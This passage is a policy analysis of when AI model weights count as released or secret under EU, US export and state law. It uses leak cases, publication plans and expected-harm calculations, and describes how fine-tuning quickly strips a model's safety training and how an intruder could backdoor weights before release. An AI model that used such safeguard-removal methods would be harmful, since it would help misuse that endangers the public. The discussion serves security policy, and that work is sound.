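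The export rules are less clear about automatic forms. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* lists anything on a public website "with no access controls" as publicly available. If a login page counts as an access control, weights behind an automatic form might not count as published. That reading seems too strict, because the regulation treats material as published if anyone can buy a subscription to it, and subscribers normally have to log in.

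The Code and the export rules can also give different results depending on the licence. A licence that bans commercial use still lets people share the file, so it shouldn't prevent publication under the export rules. A licence that forbids redistribution looks much more like a restriction on "further dissemination". Weights that anyone can download but nobody may redistribute would therefore be exempt from the Code's duty but arguably unpublished under the export rules. The Code's answer is better for security purposes, because a licence won't deter a spy or a criminal who downloads the file.

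In California, whether a model counts as deployed depends on why the developer gives access. A company has deployed its model if it lets approved businesses build products on it, but not if it only lets approved researchers test it. In Illinois, nearly every academic licence would fall under the "researching" exclusion. The purpose of access doesn't affect how easily the weights could leak, and a university with a research licence may well guard its copy less carefully than a bank with a commercial one.

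### Access through an interface only

Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that American frontier companies have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access through programming interfaces. Customers never receive the weights, so the Code's security duty continues. One of the Code's appendices specifically covers this arrangement. It calls for security reviews of software that can access the weights and for measures, such as output rate limits, that make it harder to copy the weights through the interface.

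The US government briefly treated this kind of access as an export. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models available to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department later reversed the decision, according to Lawfare.

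The Harvard Law Review essay gives good reasons to doubt that the order had a legal basis. A person who types a prompt never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The regulations also don't treat showing someone a finished program as an export of this kind, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct its source code. This weakens the reply the government could make, that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation.

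The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have argued that its models were already "published", because so many people used them. This argument is weaker than the first and conflicts with it. If customers never receive the weights, then Anthropic hasn't made the weights available to the public, with or without restrictions. Access through an interface publishes a model's answers but not its weights, however many customers a company has.

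### Weights shared with hundreds of collaborators

A research consortium may give the weights to hundreds of people at dozens of institutions without giving the public access. The Code treats those weights as unreleased and requires the consortium to keep a register of every device that holds them. The Code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably get access to unreleased parameters. In California, sharing the weights with members doesn't count as deploying the model if those members are helping to develop it. Sharing them with members doesn't violate the security clause either, which covers only "unauthorized" transfers.

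So the law treats these weights as secret, but they may not stay secret for long. Suppose that each person with a copy has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, by carelessness or on purpose, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak among n people is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^n

P is about 2 percent with 10 people and about 63 percent with 500. The 0.2 percent figure is invented, and real risks aren't independent, since colleagues share servers and bad habits. But the calculation shows why a group of mostly careful people can still be bad at keeping a secret.

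Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when outsiders got access to its Mythos model. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies, but thousands of people at those companies could probably use it, according to David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026), who said the leak "was bound to happen." The outsiders could use the model, but Anthropic still held the weights, so it could cut off anyone who shouldn't have had access, which a consortium can't do once its weights have leaked.

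A consortium's membership rules also affect whether its weights count as released. If anyone can become a "collaborator" by signing up on a website, the weights are effectively available for public download. A consortium that reviews applicants and sometimes rejects them has a better claim that its weights are unreleased.

### A public model with a private variant

Developers often keep several versions of a finished model. One may lack the training that makes the public version refuse dangerous requests. Such a version is useful for safety testing because it shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and the Code directs signatories to give their evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may publish only the safer version.

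If each set of weights counts separately, the private version's weights are still unreleased under all three tests. The Code's glossary supports counting them separately, since it says that a model's systemic risk generally includes the risk from its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. If publishing the safe version ended the security duty for every version, the developer could stop guarding the most dangerous one.

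How much the private version adds to the danger depends on how it differs from the public one. If the public version differs only in being trained to refuse, anyone with modest skills can undo that by fine-tuning it, so stealing the private version saves a thief only a little work. If the developer removed material about biological weapons from the public version's training data but not from the private version's, a thief gains knowledge that the public version doesn't have. The private version probably needs its own security programme in the second case, but hardly needs one in the first. None of the definitions separates these cases, although a signatory to the Code could reflect the difference in its Security Goal.

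### The LLaMA and miqu leaks

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers under a noncommercial licence and approved applicants one by one. Soon afterwards, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, so anyone could download them. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta didn't deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent takedown requests to websites that carried the weights.

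Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unknown model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. It performed unusually well, and people suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this within days. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight with less precision so that the model could run on cheaper machines.

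Mistral didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file, but Mensch commented on the page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". In the thread below, *Might consider attribution*, some users asked Mistral to publish the original too. One pointed out that people had already converted the leaked copy back into a more precise format several times, which makes it easier to train further but can't restore the lost detail. Another was furious with them and called it a stolen early-access model that might have had serious hidden flaws.

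Today's security duties probably would not have covered either model. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (6.5 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eighteenth of the EU threshold. The leaks are still the best examples of what happens when weights shared with a few people reach the public.

### Whether a leak ends the duty

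The Code doesn't require the developer to be the one who makes the parameters public. On a literal reading, the person who posted LLaMA on 4chan would have ended Meta's duty for those weights.

The literal reading doesn't excuse a signatory whose poor security caused a leak. That signatory broke Commitment 6, which is meant to prevent unauthorised release among other harms, before the weights became public, and the AI Office can still act on that. The signatory must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and theft of weights counts as one under the Code. The leak ends only the duty to keep guarding the weights, which would cost money and protect nobody once they are public.

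The literal reading should apply only to the version that leaked, and only if the public can actually get it. The miqu leak didn't make Mistral's full-precision original available to anyone. A thief who sells a copy of the weights to one buyer hasn't published them, and someone who posts a link that disappears after ten minutes may not have either.

California's law, by contrast, suggests that leaked weights would remain unreleased. "Release" usually means letting something go on purpose, and the clause directs companies to guard against "unauthorized modification or transfer", which fairly describes a leak. The company would therefore have to keep following its framework for the leaked weights. It can avoid this by stating in the framework when it will stop protecting weights that have leaked. California's reporting rule is weaker than the Code's because it has the same gap as New York's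 and Illinois's and gives developers 15 days instead of 72 hours.

The export rules leave open whether leaked weights count as published. During the 2016 revision, a commenter pointed out that the definition of "published" didn't seem to cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and replied that other laws dealt with such cases. Copyright and trade secret laws do, but they don't determine whether a leaked file is still subject to export controls.

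The two companies' reactions show why the developer's permission is a poor test of whether weights are still secret. Meta objected to the leak and tried to have copies removed. Mistral let the file stay up and asked for credit, which looks a bit like permission after the fact, though Mensch never offered a licence. Under that test, LLaMA would still have counted as unreleased and miqu might have counted as released, even though a criminal could get either model just as easily.

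### A model withdrawn after publication

A developer may publish weights and then take them down because it has found a dangerous ability, or because a regulator has told it to. The Code calls for signatories to withdraw or recall a model, if necessary, when its risks are no longer acceptable. For an open-weight model, the developer can only delete the official copies and ask other websites to delete theirs.

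The security duty probably doesn't resume if public weights are later taken down. Under the Code, it lasts "until" the weights are public, and nothing in Commitment 6 restarts it. The export definition covers anything that "has been made available" to the public, which suggests one posting is enough. The bureau kept that wording after hearing the objection about short postings. California's word "unreleased" most naturally means never released.

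For most models this is also the sensible result, because other people will have copied the file long before the developer changes its mind. The hard case is an accidental posting. Suppose an employee makes a folder of weights public by mistake, and a colleague notices an hour later. The Code classes accidental leakage as an insider threat, so it clearly treats this as a security failure. Whether the weights are now "released" should depend on whether anyone downloaded them during that hour. If the server's logs show no complete download of a two-terabyte file, the weights are as secret as before, and the developer should go on protecting them. If the logs show 50 downloads from unknown addresses, the secret is probably lost. None of the tests requires a developer to check the logs, but any careful developer would do so first.

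### What a workable definition has to distinguish

Whether weights count as released depends first on who can get them. Keeping them secret serves a purpose only while the developer can refuse people access. The number of people with access matters less. A model with 5,000 approved users can still be secret, though not very safely, while a publicly available one isn't secret even if only 12 people have downloaded it. In California, whether a model counts as deployed depends on the developer's purpose in giving access, but that purpose is a very poor guide to who has a copy.

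The definition must also specify which version of a model has been released. Otherwise, publishing an early checkpoint could end protection for the finished model, or publishing a safe variant could end protection for a dangerous one. "Version" needs to mean a particular set of weights, because developers can reuse one name for models with very different abilities.

Whether the developer authorised the release helps determine whether it failed in its duty, must report an incident or deserves a fine, but it shouldn't determine whether the developer has to keep guarding the weights. After the LLaMA leak, a regulator could reasonably have required Meta to explain how the weights got out, but would have gained nothing by making Meta encrypt its own copy.

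## Whether a plan to publish later weakens the duty

Project B, the large company that will publish its model after two months of tests, has the same duties during those months as Project C, which may never publish. B's managers could fairly complain that in May they must protect the weights from criminals who will be able to download them in July.

The argument for a lighter duty has three steps:

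1. The duty to secure weights exists to prevent harm from unauthorised access.
2. If the weights will be public anyway, a theft only brings that access forward.
3. Strong security before publication therefore prevents little harm, so a developer that plans to publish should need less of it.

Some of the best support for the view that a plan to publish weakens the duty comes from people who worry a great deal about stolen AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that publishing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat" than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use them. If the law lets a developer publish such weights, it seems odd to require the developer to protect them beforehand from a less harmful theft.

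But Hendrycks and colleagues don't conclude that such models need less protection. They want countries to agree never to publish models as capable as expert virologists. The argument for a lighter duty applies only to models that are safe enough to publish, and a developer that is still testing doesn't know whether its model is.

The first step also leaves out tampering. If an intruder planted a backdoor during B's two months of tests, everyone who downloaded the model in July would get it, so a plan to publish is at most a reason to relax protections for confidentiality.

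### OpenAI's delays in 2025

The second step assumes that the weights will become public. That can be uncertain even a week before the planned date, as it was for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models.

OpenAI first planned to publish its open-weight model in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. That delay had nothing to do with safety. On July 11, with publication due the following week, Altman postponed it again to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo quoted. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that he gave no new date.

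OpenAI published the weights on August 5. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision. OpenAI first tested the larger model unmodified, and it did not reach "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, in any of the three areas the policy covers: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI staff then simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking competitions. In biology, the resulting model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse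 on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. An internal advisory group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even after this training, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

Publication was therefore conditional, at least formally. The results were good, so nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the company would have withheld the model after bad ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI was working to "a moving target" set by its own framework, without outside oversight. Outside experts did comment on the test methods, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and rejected others, but the company alone made the decision.

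Someone who stole gpt-oss in early July would have had it before OpenAI decided whether it was safe to publish. Because OpenAI did publish it, the thief would have had it only about a month early. If the safety tests had gone badly, the thief would have kept a model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to release.

The tests also produced new weights that needed guarding. OpenAI now had versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused anything and that staff had deliberately made better at biology and hacking. OpenAI says it won't release them. A plan to publish the ordinary model doesn't reduce the need to secure these versions, and a careful developer will create such versions before publication, when a lighter duty would apply.

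Few developers seem to be that careful. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it this way before release. The second step of the argument is much sounder when a developer's decision to publish doesn't depend on any test, although deciding that way is less careful.

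(The EU's presumption of systemic risk probably wouldn't have covered gpt-oss. The larger model took 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible working rate for that chip, this comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, under a third of the threshold.)

### Meta's changes of plan

Developers also drop plans to publish for commercial reasons. Meta was known for its open-weight Llama models, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the model's weights private. It said it hoped to open later versions, but The Next Web (2026) thought the more likely reason was that Meta didn't want to give rivals its technical advances while it was trying to catch up with them.

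Meta then moved partway back toward publishing weights. In August it promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In early September it launched the stronger Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta still planned to publish version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish 1.3. Meta released the promised weights on October 15, announcing them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). They were most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training, according to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. A few days before that release, Meta had launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed models.

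In April 2026, Meta could have truthfully told a regulator that it hoped to publish future versions. Six months later it had published one version and was keeping its best models private. If Meta had relaxed its security because of that hope, it would also have relaxed it for the models it ended up keeping private.

Cancelling a planned release for commercial reasons is less worrying than cancelling it for safety reasons. If Meta withholds a model only to stay ahead of competitors, a theft costs Meta money but may not put the public in much more danger than publication would have, and security law is mainly about that danger.

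### What a stolen copy would lack

Even if the developer publishes the model, the published weights may differ from those a thief could have taken. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training so that it would resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to the model card, which Lambert quotes. A thief who took version 1.2 in September would have had a copy without that training or any filters Meta ran around the model.

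This matters less than it seems to, because safety training is easy to undo. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it kept its general abilities. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has repeatedly broken the leading safety methods within dozens of training steps, and that the most robust defence tested independently lasted only several hundred. An attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Anyone who can steal terabytes of data from a guarded company can presumably manage that. The public soon gets copies without safeguards anyway, and Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss.

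Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects a model more durably, but a copy stolen after pre-training has the same protection. Filtering also doesn't always work. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, with no substantial effect on the model's biology performance.

Further training after a preview can also make the published version more capable. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral opened the model to customers through an interface in early October 2026 and promised to release the weights on October 27. Mistral had released them by October 29, after three more weeks of training that improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Someone who stole the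 preview weights would have had a weaker model than the one published about three weeks later.

Missing safeguards are a serious problem mainly when tests reveal a danger and the developer retrains the model on cleaner data. A thief who stole the weights before the retraining then has a model that the developer would never have published, which is the same problem as the conditional publication discussed earlier.

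### A head start for attackers

Publishing a model gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day, but a thief who steals it earlier has it before defenders do. Suppose the model is good at finding flaws in software. After an ordinary publication, the software's maintainers can scan their own code and start fixing it. A thief with a two-month lead can scan the code first, and the maintainers won't know they need to hurry. Any flaws the thief finds stay useful until somebody fixes them, which may be long after the model is public.

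Defenders don't have to wait for the open model, though. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a software company can usually already pay for a stronger model. Attackers can too, but only on its developer's servers, where they risk detection. The head start is modest for a typical open-weight model, but it would be much larger if a developer published a model as strong as the best closed ones.

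Thieves also have less reason to steal a model that will soon be published. An intelligence agency with a limited number of skilled hackers would do better to use them against Project C. This is probably the best argument for a lighter duty, and the usual objections don't weaken it.

A plan to publish later does less to reduce the risk from insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some employees might leak weights because they believe everyone should have the technology, and a company known for open models presumably attracts such people. They have no reason to leak a model that will soon be released, but they do if the company cancels the release, and by then a leak may be dangerous. There is no known case of this, but a developer that cancels a release on safety grounds should probably tighten access to the weights before it tells the staff.

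### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. Let q be the chance that the developer eventually publishes the weights. Let E be the harm from a thief having them early, U the extra harm because the stolen copy lacks safeguards that the published one has, and H the harm from theft of a model that the developer ends up withholding. If a thief takes the weights before publication, the expected harm is:

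q(E + U) + (1 − q)H

If q = 0.9, E = 3, U = 5 and H = 100 (invented numbers in arbitrary units), the expected harm is 0.9 × (3 + 5) + 0.1 × 100 = 17.2. The one case in ten where the developer would have withheld the model accounts for 10 of this.

This result gives both sides some support. Stealing a model that the developer will certainly never publish does 100 units of harm, and a 90 percent chance of publication reduces the expected harm by more than four-fifths. But most of the remaining harm comes from the possibility that the model is never published, and that stays true until q, the chance of publication, passes about 0.93. Slightly overestimating q therefore means greatly underestimating the harm. If the real chance is 80 percent, the expected harm is 26.4 units instead of 17.2. By comparison, giving the stolen copy every safeguard of the published one would prevent only 4.5 units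 of harm.

People will argue about H more than any other number. If a developer withholds a model because of its test results, H should be higher than for an average model, because the developer has identified the model as dangerous. If the developer withholds it for commercial reasons, H might be only 20, which would lower the total to 9.2.

The chance of publication also changes during the tests. The table shows Project B over its two months, with H at 100 throughout.

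| Project B's situation | q | E | U | Expected harm from a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training over, tests not yet begun | 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 17.2 |
| Halfway, results good so far | 0.97 | 1.5 | 5 | 9.3 |
| All tests passed, upload in a week | 0.995 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tests failed, publication cancelled | 0 | – | – | 100 |

In the third row, U is zero because the stolen file would be the same as the published one. B has the same plan in the first three rows, but the expected harm falls by about 95 percent from the first to the third. Almost all that drop comes from passing the tests, so the case for relaxing B's security is weak on the day training ends and strong in the last week before publication.

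Project A, with its weekly checkpoints, is in a far better position from the start because even a withheld checkpoint would usually add little danger. With q = 0.99, E = 0.1, U = 0 and H = 5, its expected harm is about 0.15, less than a hundredth of Project B's at the start of B's tests.

The formula measures the harm from a theft but not its likelihood. Suppose each developer has a 6 percent chance of having its weights stolen each year. B's chance over two months is about 1 percent, and C's is about 17 percent if it keeps its model secret for three years. Multiplying by the harm gives 0.18 for B and 17 for C, if C never publishes. C's weights therefore pose nearly 100 times the risk, and the length of time accounts for more of the difference than the plan to publish does. Current rules already account for B's shorter time, because its duty ends when it publishes.

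### From the end of training to publication

The value of B's security depends partly on how B uses its two months. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer gradually widens access before publishing the weights. The developer might begin with a beta test or approved users, watch for unexpected uses, and then change its safeguards or plans.

Mistral's October release was much like this. Customers used Large 4 through an interface for about three weeks, and Mistral says it drew on their feedback before publishing. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models and model families from 2025. They caution that a developer may use a method without reporting it, so such releases may be more common than the reports suggest.

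A developer can also share part of a model through a split deployment, in which some of the weights run on the user's device and the rest stay on the developer's server. This lets outsiders work with the model more closely than an interface does, but attackers may be able to work out the missing part. In small models they can do so easily when the private part is small, and researchers don't yet know how much harder it gets in large ones. Developers can also give people an encrypted model that only accepts inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing versions can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Large 4 has a trillion. For now, most developers will have to choose between an interface, which keeps the weights in one place, and sharing complete copies with people they trust, which is how the LLaMA and miqu leaks began.

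A staged release is useful only if the developer can still stop it. If somebody steals the weights in the second week of a two-month testing period, the developer can test for another six weeks and find a serious danger, but cancelling the release will no longer keep the model from the thief or anyone the thief passes it to. Security during those two months mainly protects the developer's ability to change its mind, which matters most for developers who test seriously and might act on the results.

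*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers in which a developer may open a model only as far as the developer has shown to be safe. The paper points out that no common standard for this exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A model's test results alone therefore aren't enough for a regulator to estimate the chance of publication, which also depends on whose model it is.

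### Promises to publish

A developer can easily say that it plans to publish. If the law required less security from developers with such plans, Project C could announce that it expects to publish "when the time is right" and spend less on guarding its weights for years. Nobody could prove that the company was lying, and it might even believe what it said.

One reply is that some promises are much better evidence than others. The three companies above all kept their specific, near-term promises, though not always on time. Mistral's weights were out within two days of the announced date. OpenAI missed two dates and then published. Meta's "coming weeks" lasted until mid-October. Meta's vaguer hope of opening future versions came true for one version and not, so far, for the stronger ones. Three companies are a small sample, and a developer that quietly drops a plan it never announced doesn't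 appear in it. Still, a regulator could reasonably give weight to a date a few weeks away and almost none to a general commitment to openness. (Rules built around declared publication schedules are a separate question.)

A promise to publish is most believable when the developer can't break it. Suppose a developer signs a contract to publish its model's weights on July 1 whatever happens. Publication is then almost certain, which seems to justify a lighter security duty, but the developer has also promised to publish even if tests show that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the developer keeps the right to cancel, as it should, the promise is conditional, and the security duty must still account for the possibility that the model proves too dangerous to publish. A rule that lightened the duty when publication was certain would reward developers for ignoring their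 own test results.

This problem is much smaller for Project A, which routinely posts every checkpoint within a week. Anyone can check whether it has done so in past weeks, so a regulator doesn't need to judge A's intentions.

### The export exemption for fundamental research

American export law exempts some unpublished work because its authors intend to publish it. Section 734.8 of the export regulations excludes technology or software that comes out of fundamental research and "is intended to be published". A professor can therefore discuss such results with a foreign student before publication without a licence, although some of these conversations would otherwise count as exports. A separate exemption covers material that is already "published".

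The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets the conditions. The work must be research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely with each other. The researchers must be free to publish the results and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

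That last condition largely solves the problem that a promise to publish is easy to make, because it depends on whether anybody can stop the researchers from publishing rather than on what they intend. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

The regulation allows a few kinds of review before publication. A review solely to protect patent rights is acceptable if it causes only a temporary delay. A sponsor may check that the researchers haven't accidentally included its confidential information. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres may go through their institutions' own review systems. Under University of California guidance, research no longer counts as fundamental if a sponsor's review includes deciding whether to withhold the results. Once a researcher,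 institution or company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, the exemption ends and the ordinary export rules apply to those results.

The regulation doesn't apply directly to the duty to secure weights, because it doesn't mention AI models and only removes export controls. As a template for a lighter security duty, it would suit some developers much better than others.

Project A would probably qualify. It publishes everything, its volunteers have presumably accepted no restrictions, and nobody reviews checkpoints to decide whether to suppress them. Project C would not qualify, because it treats its weights as proprietary. Project B probably wouldn't either. A large company building a commercial product isn't obviously doing research of the kind that people ordinarily publish, and its engineers can't publish the weights until management agrees. Its two months of tests may also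 end in a decision to withhold the weights, and the list of acceptable reviews covers patents and sponsors' secrets but not a company's own safety tests. OpenAI's review of gpt-oss would have had the same problem.

So the export rule would favour a developer that publishes regardless of danger over one that checks for it first. That may be tolerable for physics papers, few of which turn out to be dangerous, but it would be a bad incentive for developers of very capable models. The regulation partly addresses this by still treating research as intended for publication if researchers voluntarily submit it to the US government for review and then release it in line with the outcome. A similar provision for weights could protect a developer that lets a government institute test its model before release.

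The two rules also deal with different kinds of access. The export exemption protects scientific exchange by letting researchers show unfinished work to colleagues they have chosen. A security duty guards against unauthorized access, such as theft, which isn't part of that exchange.

Timing is the biggest obstacle to applying the export rule to model weights. If a laboratory decides in June to keep its results secret, export officials can control what it sends abroad from then on, which is enough for most research. But a developer that guards its weights lightly until it cancels publication in June can't recover a copy that somebody took in May, even if it tightens security immediately.

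## The exemption for models weaker than one already public

The EU *Code of Practice* exempts a model from Commitment 6, its security commitment, if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one ..." whose weights anyone can download. Another developer's release can therefore exempt a model, but a developer's plan to publish its own model doesn't reduce its duty under the Code.

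The rationale is that someone who can download a strong model for free has no need to steal a weaker one, so guarding the weaker one costs money and prevents almost no misuse. The exemption also avoids the main problem with trusting a promise to publish, because the stronger model is already public.

This rationale concerns only copying, but the exemption lifts the whole of Commitment 6. A company may serve millions of customers with an exempt model, and an intruder could harm them by planting a backdoor in it. The company must still report a theft of the weights under Commitment 9, and Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity, has no exception for weaker models. Under the Code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so an exempt company would be unwise to drop its protection against tampering.

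### How the exemption entered the Code

The exemption was added after the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). That draft required developers to protect every systemic-risk model, regardless of its capabilities, to at least RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The duty began before training and ended only when the developer securely deleted the weights or released them openly. The draft also proposed, as a performance target, that the security measures cover 100 percent of copies and versions of unreleased weights.

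The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) kept SL3 as the minimum, and its security commitment had no exemption for weaker models either. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the second draft to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025. The final Code, published in July 2025, replaced the fixed SL3 requirement with a Security Goal that each signatory writes for itself, and added the exemption.

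A template for company safety policies changed in the same way. The first version of *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed the Code's third draft and summarised the security duty without any exemption. The August 2025 update follows the final Code and includes one, so the drafters probably added the exemption in the last round of drafting.

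The exemption was probably meant in part to keep the security duty from covering too many models. In both drafts, the drafters assumed that only a small number of models would pose systemic risk, and they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind. According to the second draft, the Code might need a more detailed system of tiers if this assumption proved wrong. A fixed threshold of 10^25 training operations covers more models as computing gets cheaper, including many that are far from the most advanced. The exemption removes the security duty from most of those without a change to the threshold.

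The final text also dropped the requirement to protect "associated assets", which both drafts had included alongside weights. The third draft defined these assets as information critical to training, such as algorithmic insights, training data and code. Commitment 6 refers only to models and their physical infrastructure. Suppose a small company finds a way to train models at a tenth of the usual cost and tests it on a modest model. A thief would have little use for that model's weights but could benefit greatly from the training code. The drafts would have required the company to protect both. Under the final Code, the model is exempt because it is weak, even though the training method may be the most valuable thing the company owns.

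The exemption is also easy to get backwards. In METR's August version, a model needs the security measures only if it is "not inferior" to "at least one open-weight model". Read literally, a model would need the measures if it matched even the worst open-weight model, which nearly every systemic-risk model does. Under the Code, a model needs them only if no open-weight model beats it, and METR presumably meant the same.

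### The American AI Diffusion Rule

American officials had used the same reasoning six months before the Code was finished. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted recipients based in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, that met certain security conditions. The bureau would normally have refused licences for most other recipients.

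The rule left out open-weight models. The bureau knew of none trained above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for now.

It also spared closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight one. The bureau explained that people who wanted to misuse AI would "have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models". This is the EU's rationale almost exactly, but the American rule went further and set out how to make the comparison:

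1. Take the most advanced published model and measure its capabilities on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The number from the second step was not supposed to fall when training methods improved, because each drop would have brought some exempt models back under control. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance, or ask the bureau to do it.

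A count of operations is easier to check than a claim about capabilities, but it can exempt a model that should be covered. Suppose the second step produces 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. But the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that closed developers have secret methods that get more capability out of the same amount of computing. If those methods were twice as efficient as the published ones, the exempt model would perform like one trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. It would then be better than the best public model, and therefore worth stealing.

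The rule did close one loophole of this kind. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by another closed model, the first model's total also included the operations used to train the second. This kept developers from making a strong model look small by training it on the outputs of a stronger one.

The rule also dealt with private adaptations of public models, which the Code's exemption doesn't mention. An adaptation was exempt from the controls unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the number from the second step. Under the Code, a private adaptation that is slightly better than every public model isn't exempt, even if it took two days to make from a model anyone can download.

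Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and the Commerce Department withdrew it that month. In June 2026, the department tried to restrict access to two named Anthropic models, but it set no general threshold and later reversed the order. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they protect any unreleased frontier weights, even outdated ones that are weaker than public models. A developer could, however, write an exemption for weaker models into its own framework.

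### Which capabilities count

"Inferior" is a clear enough word when one model is worse than another at everything. Suppose instead that a company has a private model, V, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Virology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 80 | 85 | 40 | 68.3 |
| V | 60 | 65 | 70 | 65.0 |

V is weaker on average than the best public model, so the company could claim the exemption. But anyone who stole V would get a far better virology assistant than that public model, and virology is the ability in the table most likely to help someone cause a pandemic. Neither an average nor the American rule's aggregate of benchmarks would show this.

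Commitment 6 exists to keep the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised access at an acceptable level, so the comparison should cover the abilities that create those risks. METR, following the Code, lists four main areas of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. On this reading V isn't exempt, but a model that beats every public one only at translating poetry still is, because that ability creates none of these risks.

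Cases like V may become more common because developers of open-weight models sometimes filter biology out of their training data as a safety precaution, as OpenAI did in part for gpt-oss. Where filtering works, the best public model is weak in biology, and a mediocre private model trained on unfiltered data can beat it in that field.

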